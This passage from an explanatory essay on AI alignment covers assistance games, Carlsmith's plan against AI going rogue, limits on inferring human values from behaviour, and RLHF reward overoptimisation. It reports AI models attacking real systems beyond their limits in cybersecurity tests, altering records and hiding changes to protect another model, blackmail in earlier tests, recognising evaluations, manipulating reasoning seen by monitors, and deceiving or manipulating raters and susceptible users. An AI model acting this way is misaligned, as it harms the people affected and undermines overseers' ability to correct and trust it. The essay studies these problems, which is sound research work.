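More serious incidents came from Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, in which Claude models attacked real systems during what were meant to be simulated exercises. Anthropic found that the models never strayed from the exercise they had been set, never hid what they did, and sometimes tried to stop. In Pachocki's terms, they had goal alignment without enough value alignment. Anthropic then edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but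 still attacked. This was uncertainty about the facts, and a model might handle uncertainty about people's wishes better, but the result is not encouraging.

Other models have acted against their instructions for their own reasons. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog collects cases from 2026 in which models altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript, sometimes to protect another model. It also reports substantial progress on an older test in which models had resorted to blackmail, so targeted training does help.

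CoinRun separates inner from outer failure more cleanly than any of these cases, because its experimenters knew that the reward was right. If Claude's training rewarded finishing a task and seldom penalised getting round a barrier, the fault lay in the reward, and a better reward might fix it. Anthropic apparently took that possibility seriously. It paused some of its reinforcement learning after the cybersecurity incidents, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that some high-risk training environments stayed paused until staff could review them or improve the monitoring.

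### Following instructions, and following principles

If developers can't count on installing a full set of values, they could aim for something smaller. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wants AI systems that don't go rogue, meaning that they don't seize options which would let them escape human control. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, breaks this into four steps:

1. Make the system follow instructions in situations where it couldn't successfully go rogue, and measure accurately whether it does.
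2. Make sure it isn't faking good behaviour there.
3. Study how its behaviour generalises, still in safe situations, until there is good reason to expect it to follow instructions in dangerous ones.
4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

Developers can't rehearse the last part, because if a system fails the real test, they may not get another try. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". He thinks the first three steps are all deep problems and the fourth may be comparatively easy.

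The plan requires less of training than Russell's does. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that even a system with quite alien motives could be safe if it follows instructions in the situations that matter. It wouldn't need to share human values or hold an accurate probability distribution over them.

But instructions can be wrong, as in the story of Midas. In the cybersecurity tests, people who believed the targets were simulated told the models to attack them, and the models followed those instructions. Under Carlsmith's fourth step, someone would have had to add an instruction such as "stop if the target may be real", and the edited transcript suggests that a model also has to give such doubts enough weight. His plan is meant to prevent a loss of control, and it leaves open how well the instructions serve people other than those who give them.

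Written principles are meant to cover the cases that instructions miss. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised its guidance for models around five values: faithfulness to human intent (the foundation), harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover.

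The new document treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. This is close to Russell's third principle, under which a command is evidence of people's preferences, not the goal itself. But OpenAI also sets firm limits that a model may not reason its way past, whereas in a pure assistance game the machine's behavior depends entirely on its estimate of what people want. The document can only describe how a model should behave, so Pachocki's doubts about training a model to follow written principles apply to this version as much as to the last.

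### What assistance games could still contribute

A supporter of assistance games can answer that someone has to decide what counts as good behaviour before any training method can reward it or test for it, and that an assistance game defines good behaviour unusually precisely. Hubinger, who worries about inner alignment more than most, also says that developers need to define clearly what "being an aligned model" means and make all their training consistent with it.

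He has a practical reason. By default, a network in reinforcement learning isn't told what the reward is, and finds behaviour that scores well by something like blind search. This is very different from Russell's uncertainty, since the network needn't have any beliefs about the reward. Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing an AI that flatters reward models, then trained the model to show some of that AI's traits. The model picked up the others without further training. If the same works for good traits, developers could write documents describing an assistant that asks when it is unsure and accepts correction, and reward only the traits they can easily check.

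The assistance game may also have an advantage as a training environment, because the human's goal changes from one episode to the next and an assistant that ignores the human will score badly. In CoinRun, the agent could ignore the goal because it never moved. AssistanceZero faced far too many possible houses to do well by learning to build one of them. But its designers built in some of its uncertainty by having it predict the human's goal separately from choosing its moves.

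Anything that stays fixed during training can still mislead the assistant. If the simulated human always answers honestly, or always notices a misplaced wall, the network may learn to rely on that. It could then satisfy the simulated human but misjudge real ones. So the reply shows that a specification is necessary and that this one has some useful properties, but a network trained on it can still misgeneralise.

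### Uncertainty or habit?

Chatbots already ask clarifying questions and defer to their users. They may do this because they represent several things the user could want, and expect to learn which is right, or because raters liked questions in similar situations and asking became a habit.

An AI system's deference to people tells an observer very little about its other values. Hubinger wrote that he would find it hard to choose between the extrapolated values of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, and those of an ordinary person, largely because he expected Claude to defer to people on such questions. A commenter on his essay asked whether a rock with "just ask Evan" written on it wouldn't then be even better.

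The mathematics of asking suggests a way to test whether a robot asks merely out of habit. If the right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing, as before, a robot that gives probability p to its best guess gains 10 × (1 − p) on average from a true answer. It should therefore ask only when that gain exceeds what it loses by asking, whereas a robot that asks out of habit has no such threshold.

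| Situation | Reward-uncertain robot | Robot that always asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% sure, asking costs 1 | Asks (9 against 6) | Asks |
| 95% sure, asking costs 1 | Pours (9 against 9.5) | Asks |
| 95% sure, asking costs 0.1 | Asks (9.9 against 9.5) | Asks |
| 60% sure, asking costs 1, the answer will be random | Pours (5 against 6) | Asks |

Researchers could run this test on a language model by having it predict the user's answer before it decides whether to ask, then varying how burdensome a question is and how reliable the answer is. The tasks should be nothing like those it was trained on, because a more elaborate habit could reproduce the whole table for drinks. Researchers should also check whether the model uses what it learns. For example, if a user turns down a cheap flight because it leaves at five in the morning, that should affect which train the model books for her next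 month.

A model that passed the test in enough unfamiliar settings would have reward uncertainty in the sense that matters for the off-switch theorem, because the theorem is about a machine's choices and not its internal workings. But a model may recognise that it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra often did. Researchers could then look inside the network for its estimate of what the user wants, alter that estimate and see whether the model asks more or less often. Hubinger hopes that such methods will be more reliable than watching behaviour, since a more capable model gets better at acting aligned but not obviously at hiding its thoughts. Pachocki also sees great value in monitors with direct access to a network's internals, partly because OpenAI has relied on reading its models' written reasoning and the models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning.

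People who want shutdown to be independent of learned values might prefer the habit. The robot in the last column still asks when it is 99.9 per cent sure and wrong. But it asks only in situations that trigger the habit. Claude has been trained to respect people's wishes, and it still didn't stop at the access token.

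## Whether human values can be inferred from behaviour

A machine that aimed only at what people want would still have to find out what that is, and Russell expects it to learn this mainly from their behaviour. How much behaviour can reveal is partly a mathematical question, and the answers are less encouraging than the coffee and tea example suggests.

### A person who never makes mistakes

In the easiest case, the machine watches a perfectly rational person for as long as it likes. Ng and Russell began with this case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they described all the reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal. The roboticist Songhwai Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives their condition for rewards that depend only on the state:

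average V after the chosen action ≥ average V after any other action, in every state.

Here V is the total reward the person can expect from the next state onwards. If the reward is zero everywhere, V is zero everywhere and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, so a reward of zero fits any behaviour.

Even after the zero reward is ruled out, more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour. In the kitchen from the first section, heating the water works nine times in ten and each step of delay multiplies rewards by 0.9. If the owner always heats the water before pouring, the robot learns only that a cold drink is worth at most about 89 per cent as much to her as a hot one. Values of 10 for hot and 2 for cold fit this, as do 10 for hot and 8 for cold.

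In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues worked out which differences between reward functions would stay hidden even with unlimited data. A person's mistakes can reveal some differences. A noisily rational owner sometimes pours the water cold, and does so more often when she loses less by it, so a robot that knows her β can tell rewards of 10 and 2 from rewards of 10 and 8. Two kinds of difference between reward functions still stay hidden.

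The first is a reward that is given early and taken back later. Suppose a reward function adds 4.5 when the water gets hot and subtracts 5 from the reward for the drink poured from it. The drink comes one step later, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the subtraction is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The two changes cancel, and the owner behaves as before.

The second is a shift of reward between the possible results of a single action. Suppose the function adds 1 whenever heating works and subtracts 9 whenever it fails. On average this adds 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so again her behaviour stays the same.

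Neither matters while the robot works in the kitchen where it learned, because both leave the ranking of every possible plan unchanged. But if the owner buys a worse kettle that works only half the time, the second reward function subtracts 4 on average for each attempt to heat water, and the robot may conclude that she hates using the kettle. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the new environment works differently from the old one, the learned reward can give an action any value. This strong result requires reward functions that depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

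The same problem arises in a less contrived example. If the new kettle works only one time in ten, waiting for hot water is worth about 47 per cent of a hot drink. An owner who values a hot drink at 10 and a cold one at 2 should keep trying, while one who values them at 10 and 8 should give up and drink it cold. If perfectly rational, both would have behaved identically with the old kettle. The remedy is to watch people in several environments, which Skalse and colleagues also recommend.

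### When the machine doesn't know how rational she is

Variety is no longer enough if the person may be irrational in ways the machine has no information about. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns her rewards into behaviour and includes all her biases. The machine observes only the behaviour. Even when they assumed it had complete information about what she would do in every situation, they found three simple accounts of her planner and rewards that fit her behaviour.

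| What she wants | How she plans |
| --- | --- |
| 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Rationally: she takes the action with the highest reward |
| The negative of that | Anti-rationally: she takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Nothing | Indifferently: she would do the same things whatever the rewards were |

All three accounts predict everything she will ever do. The trick in the second row works on any sensible account of her. If we reverse the sign of every reward and suppose that she pursues the opposite of what she wants, the predictions stay the same. A programming mistake gave Carey's machine a wrong sign, but her behaviour gives no evidence of which sign is right, even to a machine with perfect code.

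The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and show that it doesn't help. The simplest account that fits must contain enough information to work out her behaviour. A few more lines of code can turn that behaviour into any of the three accounts in the table, for instance by assigning a reward of 1 to whatever she does, so none of the three can be much longer than the simplest account. Reversing the signs in a sensible account also takes only a line or two, so simplicity can't distinguish what she wants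 from its exact opposite.

The length of an account depends on the programming language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest, but only by building the answer into the language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the sensible account is more complicated than the absurd ones, so that a preference for simplicity would favour an absurd one. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after seeing the last digits of their own social security numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human irrationality would have to include thousands of such details. The conjecture seems plausible, but the main result doesn't need it, because simplicity already fails to separate a reward from its negative.

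No designer would believe that people always choose what they want least, and assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want rules out such absurd accounts. But that assumption comes from the designer, not the data. It also leaves the more ordinary problem of deciding which of a person's regular choices are mistakes.

### Nine sodas and one water

Suppose a robot watches someone choose between soda and water ten times, and she takes soda nine times. The robot assumes that she is noisily rational, picking the drink she prefers nine times in ten.

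If she prefers soda, the probability of these ten choices in the order they happened is 0.9⁹ × 0.1. If she prefers water, it is 0.1⁹ × 0.9. Dividing the first by the second gives

0.9⁹ × 0.1 / (0.1⁹ × 0.9) = 9⁹ / 9 = 9⁸ = 43,046,721.

The data favour "prefers soda" by about 43 million to 1. A robot that started out undecided is now practically certain.

A third possibility is that she prefers water but chooses soda nine times in ten out of habit. This predicts her choices exactly as well as "prefers soda" does, so her choices are not evidence for either explanation over the other.

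| Hypothesis | Chance of soda each time | Belief before | Belief after ten choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers soda | 90% | 50% | 91% |
| Prefers water, with random slips | 10% | 45% | almost 0 |
| Prefers water, with a soda habit | 90% | 5% | 9% |

The chance that she prefers water is now 9 per cent instead of one in 43 million, and it will stay near 9 per cent after a thousand more choices in the same proportions. Both robots saw the same ten drinks, but the first was much more confident because its model of the human did not allow for habits.

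This affects how much protection reward uncertainty gives. If the right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing, the second robot gains about 0.9 on average from a true answer, so it will ask her if asking reduces the reward by less than that. The first robot gains less than a millionth, so it won't ask. It was uncertain about her reward at the start, as Russell recommends, but it was certain about how she makes choices.

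### How wrong the model of the human can be

Every model of human behaviour is wrong to some extent, so it matters how much error reward learning can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for the usual models, assuming unlimited data. A machine that assumes perfect rationality has no guarantee if that assumption is at all wrong. If a machine instead assumes noisy rationality and is wrong only about β, the parameter that sets how noisy human choices are, the reward it learns still ranks every possible policy correctly.

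Its *best* policies are right under much larger errors. The person's mistakes can follow almost any pattern, as long as she takes every action occasionally and the best action most often. This covers much human carelessness, but it excludes the soda habit, addiction and chronic procrastination, because in those cases she seldom takes the best action.

The guarantee also requires the machine to know how heavily the person discounts the future and what each of her actions is likely to lead to. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that small errors in this knowledge would cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Two years later, they proved that the errors in the reward need not be small.

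Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in the opposite order, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If the machine is wrong, however slightly, about the discount factor or the probabilities of an action's outcomes, it has no guarantee of learning a reward function closer than 0.5 to the true one.

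Suppose a person can walk straight home, which is worth 1 to her, or take a detour that brings a gain of 900 now and a loss of 1,000 one step later. Her discount factor is 0.9, so the detour is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, and she walks straight home. A machine that assumes a discount factor of 0.89 would use the same rewards to value the detour at 900 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 10, and so predict that she takes it. When she doesn't, the machine rejects her true rewards and looks for others. An error of only 0.0001 has the same effect if the gain is 90,000 and the later loss is 100,000.

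Errors about what an action leads to can reverse a reward. In one of the paper's examples, the floor is so slippery that someone who steps right is equally likely to go straight right, slide diagonally up or slide diagonally down. One reward function could give 1 for each of these results. Another could give −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Nobody could tell the two functions apart by watching a person on this floor. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first would give 1 for stepping right and the second would give −1.

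These are worst cases. One troublesome pair of reward functions is enough to defeat the guarantee, and few people have a reason to value detours at 900 and then −1,000. Designers could exclude such strange rewards in advance, and Skalse and Abate agree that this might restore some guarantees, but the designers would have to be sure they hadn't also excluded the true reward. Milli and colleagues' robot, which had no way to represent decaf, shows what can happen when designers exclude the true reward.

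Even when a person's rewards are not strange, a machine can misjudge them by being wrong about which options the person had. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier work showing that this error can be catastrophic. If the shop had run out of water on nine of the ten days, the soda buyer's choices would be very weak evidence of what she likes.

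### Unlimited data

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, argued in 2015 that these problems don't shrink as machines become better at predicting people. He imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He called this the *easy* goal inference problem and considered it wide open.

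His reason is that even a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine copy her. To do better than she does, the machine has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes. A perfect copy of the soda buyer would serve soda nine times in ten, so she would get her favourite drink 90 per cent of the time if she prefers soda and 10 per cent if she prefers water. A machine that knew which she preferred could get it right every time, but it can't learn that from the table. The answer depends on what Christiano calls the error model, and nobody can judge an error model by how well it predicts.

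The Minecraft experiment fits his argument. The simulated builder that best predicted people's behaviour was about as slow as they were. AssistanceZero could improve on it because the correct goal was known during training.

Christiano grants that the approach works in narrow areas where people behave fairly rationally and a simple model of their mistakes is roughly right, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company. He also isn't sure that the general problem has an answer. He thinks advances in cognitive science might solve it, but are more likely to show that the question isn't well defined.

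### Learning the biases as well

If assuming the wrong biases is dangerous, a machine could try to learn people's biases from data along with their rewards. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A machine that assumed she was biased towards short-term pleasure might conclude that she enjoys writing at night, and delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

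The researchers tested the idea on simulated people moving around small grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, took long routes to avoid temptation, or misjudged the chance of slipping. Each type also had a version that made random mistakes. A neural network learned how a person plans, and the researchers then searched for the rewards that would make the network behave as the person did.

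They knew about Armstrong and Mindermann's result, so they helped the network in one of two ways. The network either trained on 7,000 examples with known rewards or started as a nearly rational planner and was then adjusted. They scored each method by planning perfectly for the rewards it inferred, then measuring what share of the maximum true reward that plan earned.

| Method | Share of the best possible reward |
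| --- | --- |
| Assume the person is perfectly rational | 67% |
| Assume the person is noisily rational | 80% |
| Learn the biases, with some rewards known | 90% |
| Learn the biases, starting from near-rationality | 86% |
| Learn the biases with neither kind of help | 3% |

Learning the biases did better on average than assuming the wrong ones. The last row shows that, without help, the network recovered almost nothing of what people wanted, yet predicted their actions better. For the perfectly rational person, it predicted 72 per cent of her moves in new grids, against 64 per cent for the network that started near rationality. Christiano's argument would lead us to expect this result, which means that good predictions are not evidence that a machine has correctly inferred anyone's values.

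The learned planner was also rather inaccurate. When the researchers replaced it with an exact model of a rational person, the method earned 98 per cent of the possible reward with people who were rational, but only 9 per cent with people who made random mistakes. Better networks should reduce the inaccuracy, but they would still need one of the two kinds of help.

Both kinds have limits with real people. Experimenters know someone's reward only if they assigned it, and a person may plan differently in an assigned task than in her own life. Starting near rationality assumes that the person is mostly right, so it doesn't fit the soda buyer.

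A bias can help a machine infer what a person values, if the machine knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two prizes she prefers, so her choice doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the prize she prefers. A machine that knew she was an optimist would learn her preference from this one move.

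### Using more than one kind of evidence

The robot could also ask the soda buyer. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of information reduces ambiguity whenever each rules out something that the other can't. They add that most sources leave similar things undetermined if they all come from a single environment. The most informative source they studied was comparisons between short pieces of behaviour, which in theory determine nearly everything about the reward if the person's errors follow the noisily rational formula exactly. They find that error-free comparisons reveal less, because they show which piece she prefers but not by how much.

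Suppose the robot gives a 9 per cent chance that she would rather drink water, and she then tells it that she would. If people who prefer water say so 95 per cent of the time, and people who prefer soda claim to prefer water 30 per cent of the time because it sounds healthier, the chance rises to 24 per cent. If people who prefer soda make this claim only 1 per cent of the time, it rises to 90 per cent. How much the robot can learn from her answer therefore depends on another assumption about people, which is how often they misreport their preferences.

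Corrections have the same weakness. If the robot brings water and she swaps it for soda, the swap could reflect her taste or her habit. Armstrong and Mindermann's result formally covers her statements and corrections too, because both are behaviour.

In practice, using several kinds of evidence still helps a lot, because different biases affect them. Habit may lead a person to reach for soda without affecting what she says an hour later, and a wish to sound healthy may affect what she says but not what she drinks alone. If her statements, her corrections and her choices in unfamiliar shops all point the same way, they are unlikely to all be misleading. When they disagree, the robot needs to know which to trust, and it can't infer that from her behaviour.

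### Stating the assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers should explicitly build in some assumptions about what counts as a reasonable reward or a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. People must already use some, because they constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree on those judgments, which they couldn't do from observation and a preference for simple explanations alone. A designer might assume, for example, that a choice was probably a mistake if the person regrets it the next day and would have paid to prevent it.

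Such a rule would get the soda buyer right if she really does regret her sodas. But people disagree about some of these rules. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They cite another in which people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Designers would have to choose among these judgements, much as they have to choose what counts as full information when they idealise preferences.

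Researchers could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. He can beat her hand only if he holds one unlikely pair of cards, but he is betting confidently. She calls, which fits two explanations. She may want his money and be judging by the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be judging by his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, researchers could read her code to see whether she calculated the odds or studied Bob's face. With a human Alice, they would first have to work out which brain activity represents what.

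### What language models already know

Christiano wrote before conversational language models existed, and his argument concerns a machine that starts with only behaviour. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text in which people explain one another's mistakes, including text about people who drink too much soda and wish they didn't, and students who never leave enough time. If people share normative assumptions, this text contains them.

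This is the most promising reply, because it supplies what the theorem shows is missing. A robot with such a model would probably have thought of the soda habit without its designers' help. It could also give habits a sensible prior probability and ask about them in words.

Christiano's argument still applies, though, because the model has learned what people *say* about mistakes. That is enough where people judge well, but where they share a blind spot, an accurate model of their judgements will reproduce it, and better prediction won't remove it. The text also contains the judgements of both the Americans and the Indians, so someone still has to decide whose the machine should use, or let it choose by a rule that nobody wrote down. A model that can describe a person's values correctly may still not act on them, as the previous section explained.

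The reply is therefore strongest for everyday help, where many people have written sensibly about the same situation, and weakest for unprecedented decisions, where a highly capable machine would be most useful.

### How to find out

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone doesn't determine what a person wants, however much of it a machine observes. It is not yet known whether behaviour together with a few reasonable assumptions determines what the person wants well enough to act on.

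The easiest test is to interpret the same records of behaviour using several plausible models of the human, including some with habits, false beliefs and short-sightedness, and compare what the machine would then do. If the machine would act the same way under every model, the choice between them hardly matters. If it would offer soda under one and water under another, the difference comes from the assumptions, and more data of the same kind won't resolve it. A machine could run this comparison itself and ask for help whenever the results differed. This would extend the uncertainty Russell proposes about the reward to the model of the human, but it would require more computation and more questions.

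A harder test needs people whose wishes are recorded separately from their behaviour. Researchers could recruit people who want to drink less, save more or finish a thesis, and have them write down their aims in advance. The machine would be given only a record of what they did afterwards. It would pass if it inferred the aims of those who failed to live up to them, without attributing hidden wishes to people who had changed their minds. Running the test with and without a language model would show how much the model's knowledge of people adds, and running it in several countries would show whose assumptions the model had learned.

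Shah and colleagues' experiment also needs repeating with real people. The machine would learn their biases in tasks with assigned goals, then infer their goals in very different tasks. If the biases carried over, designers could measure them in the laboratory and use the results elsewhere. If they didn't, the machine would need known goals in every new area of life, but nobody can assign a person's goal for a choice like where to live.

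## What happens when a learned reward is optimised hard

Developers already infer rewards from human behaviour on a large scale. In RLHF, they infer a reward from raters' choices between two answers, then train a language model to score well on it. The inferred reward is always somewhat wrong, because raters make mistakes and the data are limited. RLHF is therefore a good way to study what happens when a model optimises a slightly wrong reward very hard.

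### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model that already answers fairly well writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. After thousands of these comparisons, developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. The difference between two scores should predict the rater's choice:

P(rater prefers answer 2 to answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₂ − r₁)))

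This is the noisily rational formula with two options and β = 1. When the scores differ by 3, it predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring answer 95 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to raters' choices. A choice given a probability of 95 per cent adds −0.05 to the sum and one given 5 per cent adds −3, so training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

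The developers then train the language model to get high scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, give the usual objective:

average score − λ × divergence from the starting model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how differently two models spread their probability over possible answers, and is zero if they are identical. The penalty discourages answers unlike those the reward model learned from, because its scores for them are less reliable.

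Suppose the starting model gives a plain answer nine times in ten and a flattering one the other time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(score/λ), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, the model gives the flattering answer 45 per cent of the time. This rises to 86 per cent with λ = 0.5 and 100 per cent with no penalty.

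Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to optimise. The model writes n answers and returns the one with the highest score. The divergence from the original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

Lang, Foote, Russell and colleagues (2024) note in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that RLHF can be seen as a special case of an assistance problem, in which people act only by stating preferences. It is a very simplified case, because developers keep one best-fitting reward instead of a distribution over rewards, and usually hold it fixed while they train the system on it. A user's objection to an answer becomes part of the model's next prompt, so the model may well respond to it, but the objection doesn't change the reward model's scores.

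### How true quality rises and then falls

To measure the damage, researchers need to know the true reward, and asking people about every answer is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

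The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b × log d)

Here a and b depend on the reward model and its data. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and falls back to zero at d = 10. Someone watching only the proxy score would see steady progress throughout. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, so observed peaks come at much smaller d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

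Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the usual range, and a reward model that has learned this will keep favouring longer answers well past the point where length helps. Random error alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, bell-curve noise with the same spread, half of every gain in proxy score would be real, and true quality would never drop.

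Larger proxies and more data delayed the fall in gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model didn't overoptimise more than a small one. The divergence penalty brought no measurable gain in gold score for a given divergence, so it acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

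They also calculated the effect of splitting the training into k rounds and collecting fresh labels for each. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, reinforcement learning gains an extra b × d × log k. With b = 0.1 and d = 10, four rounds would add about 1.4. Although this is a calculation rather than an experimental result, it suggests that collecting fresh human labels helps considerably.

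More recent work asks how far a given amount of data can take a system. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, imagine a pool of possible answers whose qualities follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of K, no method can beat the starting model on average by more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

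where p is the fraction of the pool that is relevant to any one prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise this ceiling, and it risks overoptimisation. If p = 1, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, while 300,000 allow 5.2σ. Three hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by about a third. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, a law of this shape accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

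The limit applies however a system uses the comparisons, even if the system is a perfect Bayesian. In this model, representing uncertainty can prevent waste, but only more evidence from people can raise the limit. The proof assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other's, so a comparison gives no information about answers that weren't in it. Real reward models can generalise from one answer to another, but the law still fitted them well.

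### Errors that the penalty doesn't catch

The divergence penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous mistakes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as true quality plus an error, and ask how quickly large errors become rare. An error is light-tailed if its probability shrinks at least exponentially as its size grows, and heavy-tailed if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target.)

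Suppose a model is trained to give a wildly overrated answer just often enough to raise its average score by at least 10. Before this training, its chance of scoring above t was 1/t² in the heavy-tailed case below and exp(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Score of the overrated answer | How often the trained model gives it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
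| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the error in the learned reward is light-tailed, the model incurs a penalty for raising its score. If the error is heavy-tailed, the penalty shrinks as the model exploits larger mistakes, until it is practically zero. The model can then exploit a huge mistake in one answer in 100,000 and leave the rest unchanged, so the average score rises sharply but users are no better off. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for any heavy-tailed error. They also show that relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit.

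In tests of two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. The tests also included a search for inputs with extreme scores. Using the best of these inputs 1 per cent of the time would have meant a divergence of about 13 for a gain of roughly 0.02 points. Current systems therefore seem fairly safe from this particular failure, and capping the reward would prevent it. But the independence assumption probably fails in practice, and many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed, so future rewards based on them may be less safe.

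The existence of a bad policy doesn't mean that training will find it, and the same is true of the spiked value functions of Cross and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both the score and the divergence.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

So far, the true reward has been the gold model's score or the rater's judgement. But a rater can be wrong about what the system did. Lang and colleagues study raters who see only part of the system's work, such as a log file, and judge the rest by what they believe happened.

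Suppose a user asks an assistant to install some software, and the assistant can suppress error messages. A failure that the user can see is worth −5 to her. A hidden failure is worth −7, because she then has to find out why nothing works. Skipping the installation is worth 0. If the log is empty, she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80 per cent chance that it skipped the job, so she rates the outcome at 0.2 × (−7) = −1.4. Hiding a failure therefore raises her rating from −5 to −1.4 while making her worse off. It has this effect on the rating unless she puts the chance of a hidden failure above 71 per cent.

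Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which the system gives up something of value to look better. For example, if a user wrongly suspects that an assistant skipped a task, it may produce pages of logs to show that it did the work, even though she would rather not read them. Lang and colleagues prove that if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't actually the best must show at least one of these faults.

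Designers could tell the learning algorithm what the rater saw and what she tends to believe. In four small simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the corrected version found it in three, once by luck. In the remaining test, the rater's comparisons didn't contain enough information. A successful installation looked the same to her whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so her choices revealed only the average value of the two cases. Some reward functions that fitted all her choices gave a very high value to suppressing errors. More data of the same kind could not have ruled them out, but a question about suppressed errors might have.

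A model can also manipulate users into giving it good ratings. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive these users. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else.

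Manipulation of susceptible users is hard to catch with spot checks. An auditor who reads conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36 per cent chance of finding no susceptible user. Russell would have the machine treat a thumbs-up as evidence of what the user wants, and a thumbs-up obtained by manipulation is poor evidence. This removes the incentive to manipulate only if the machine's model of people includes the possibility of manipulation.

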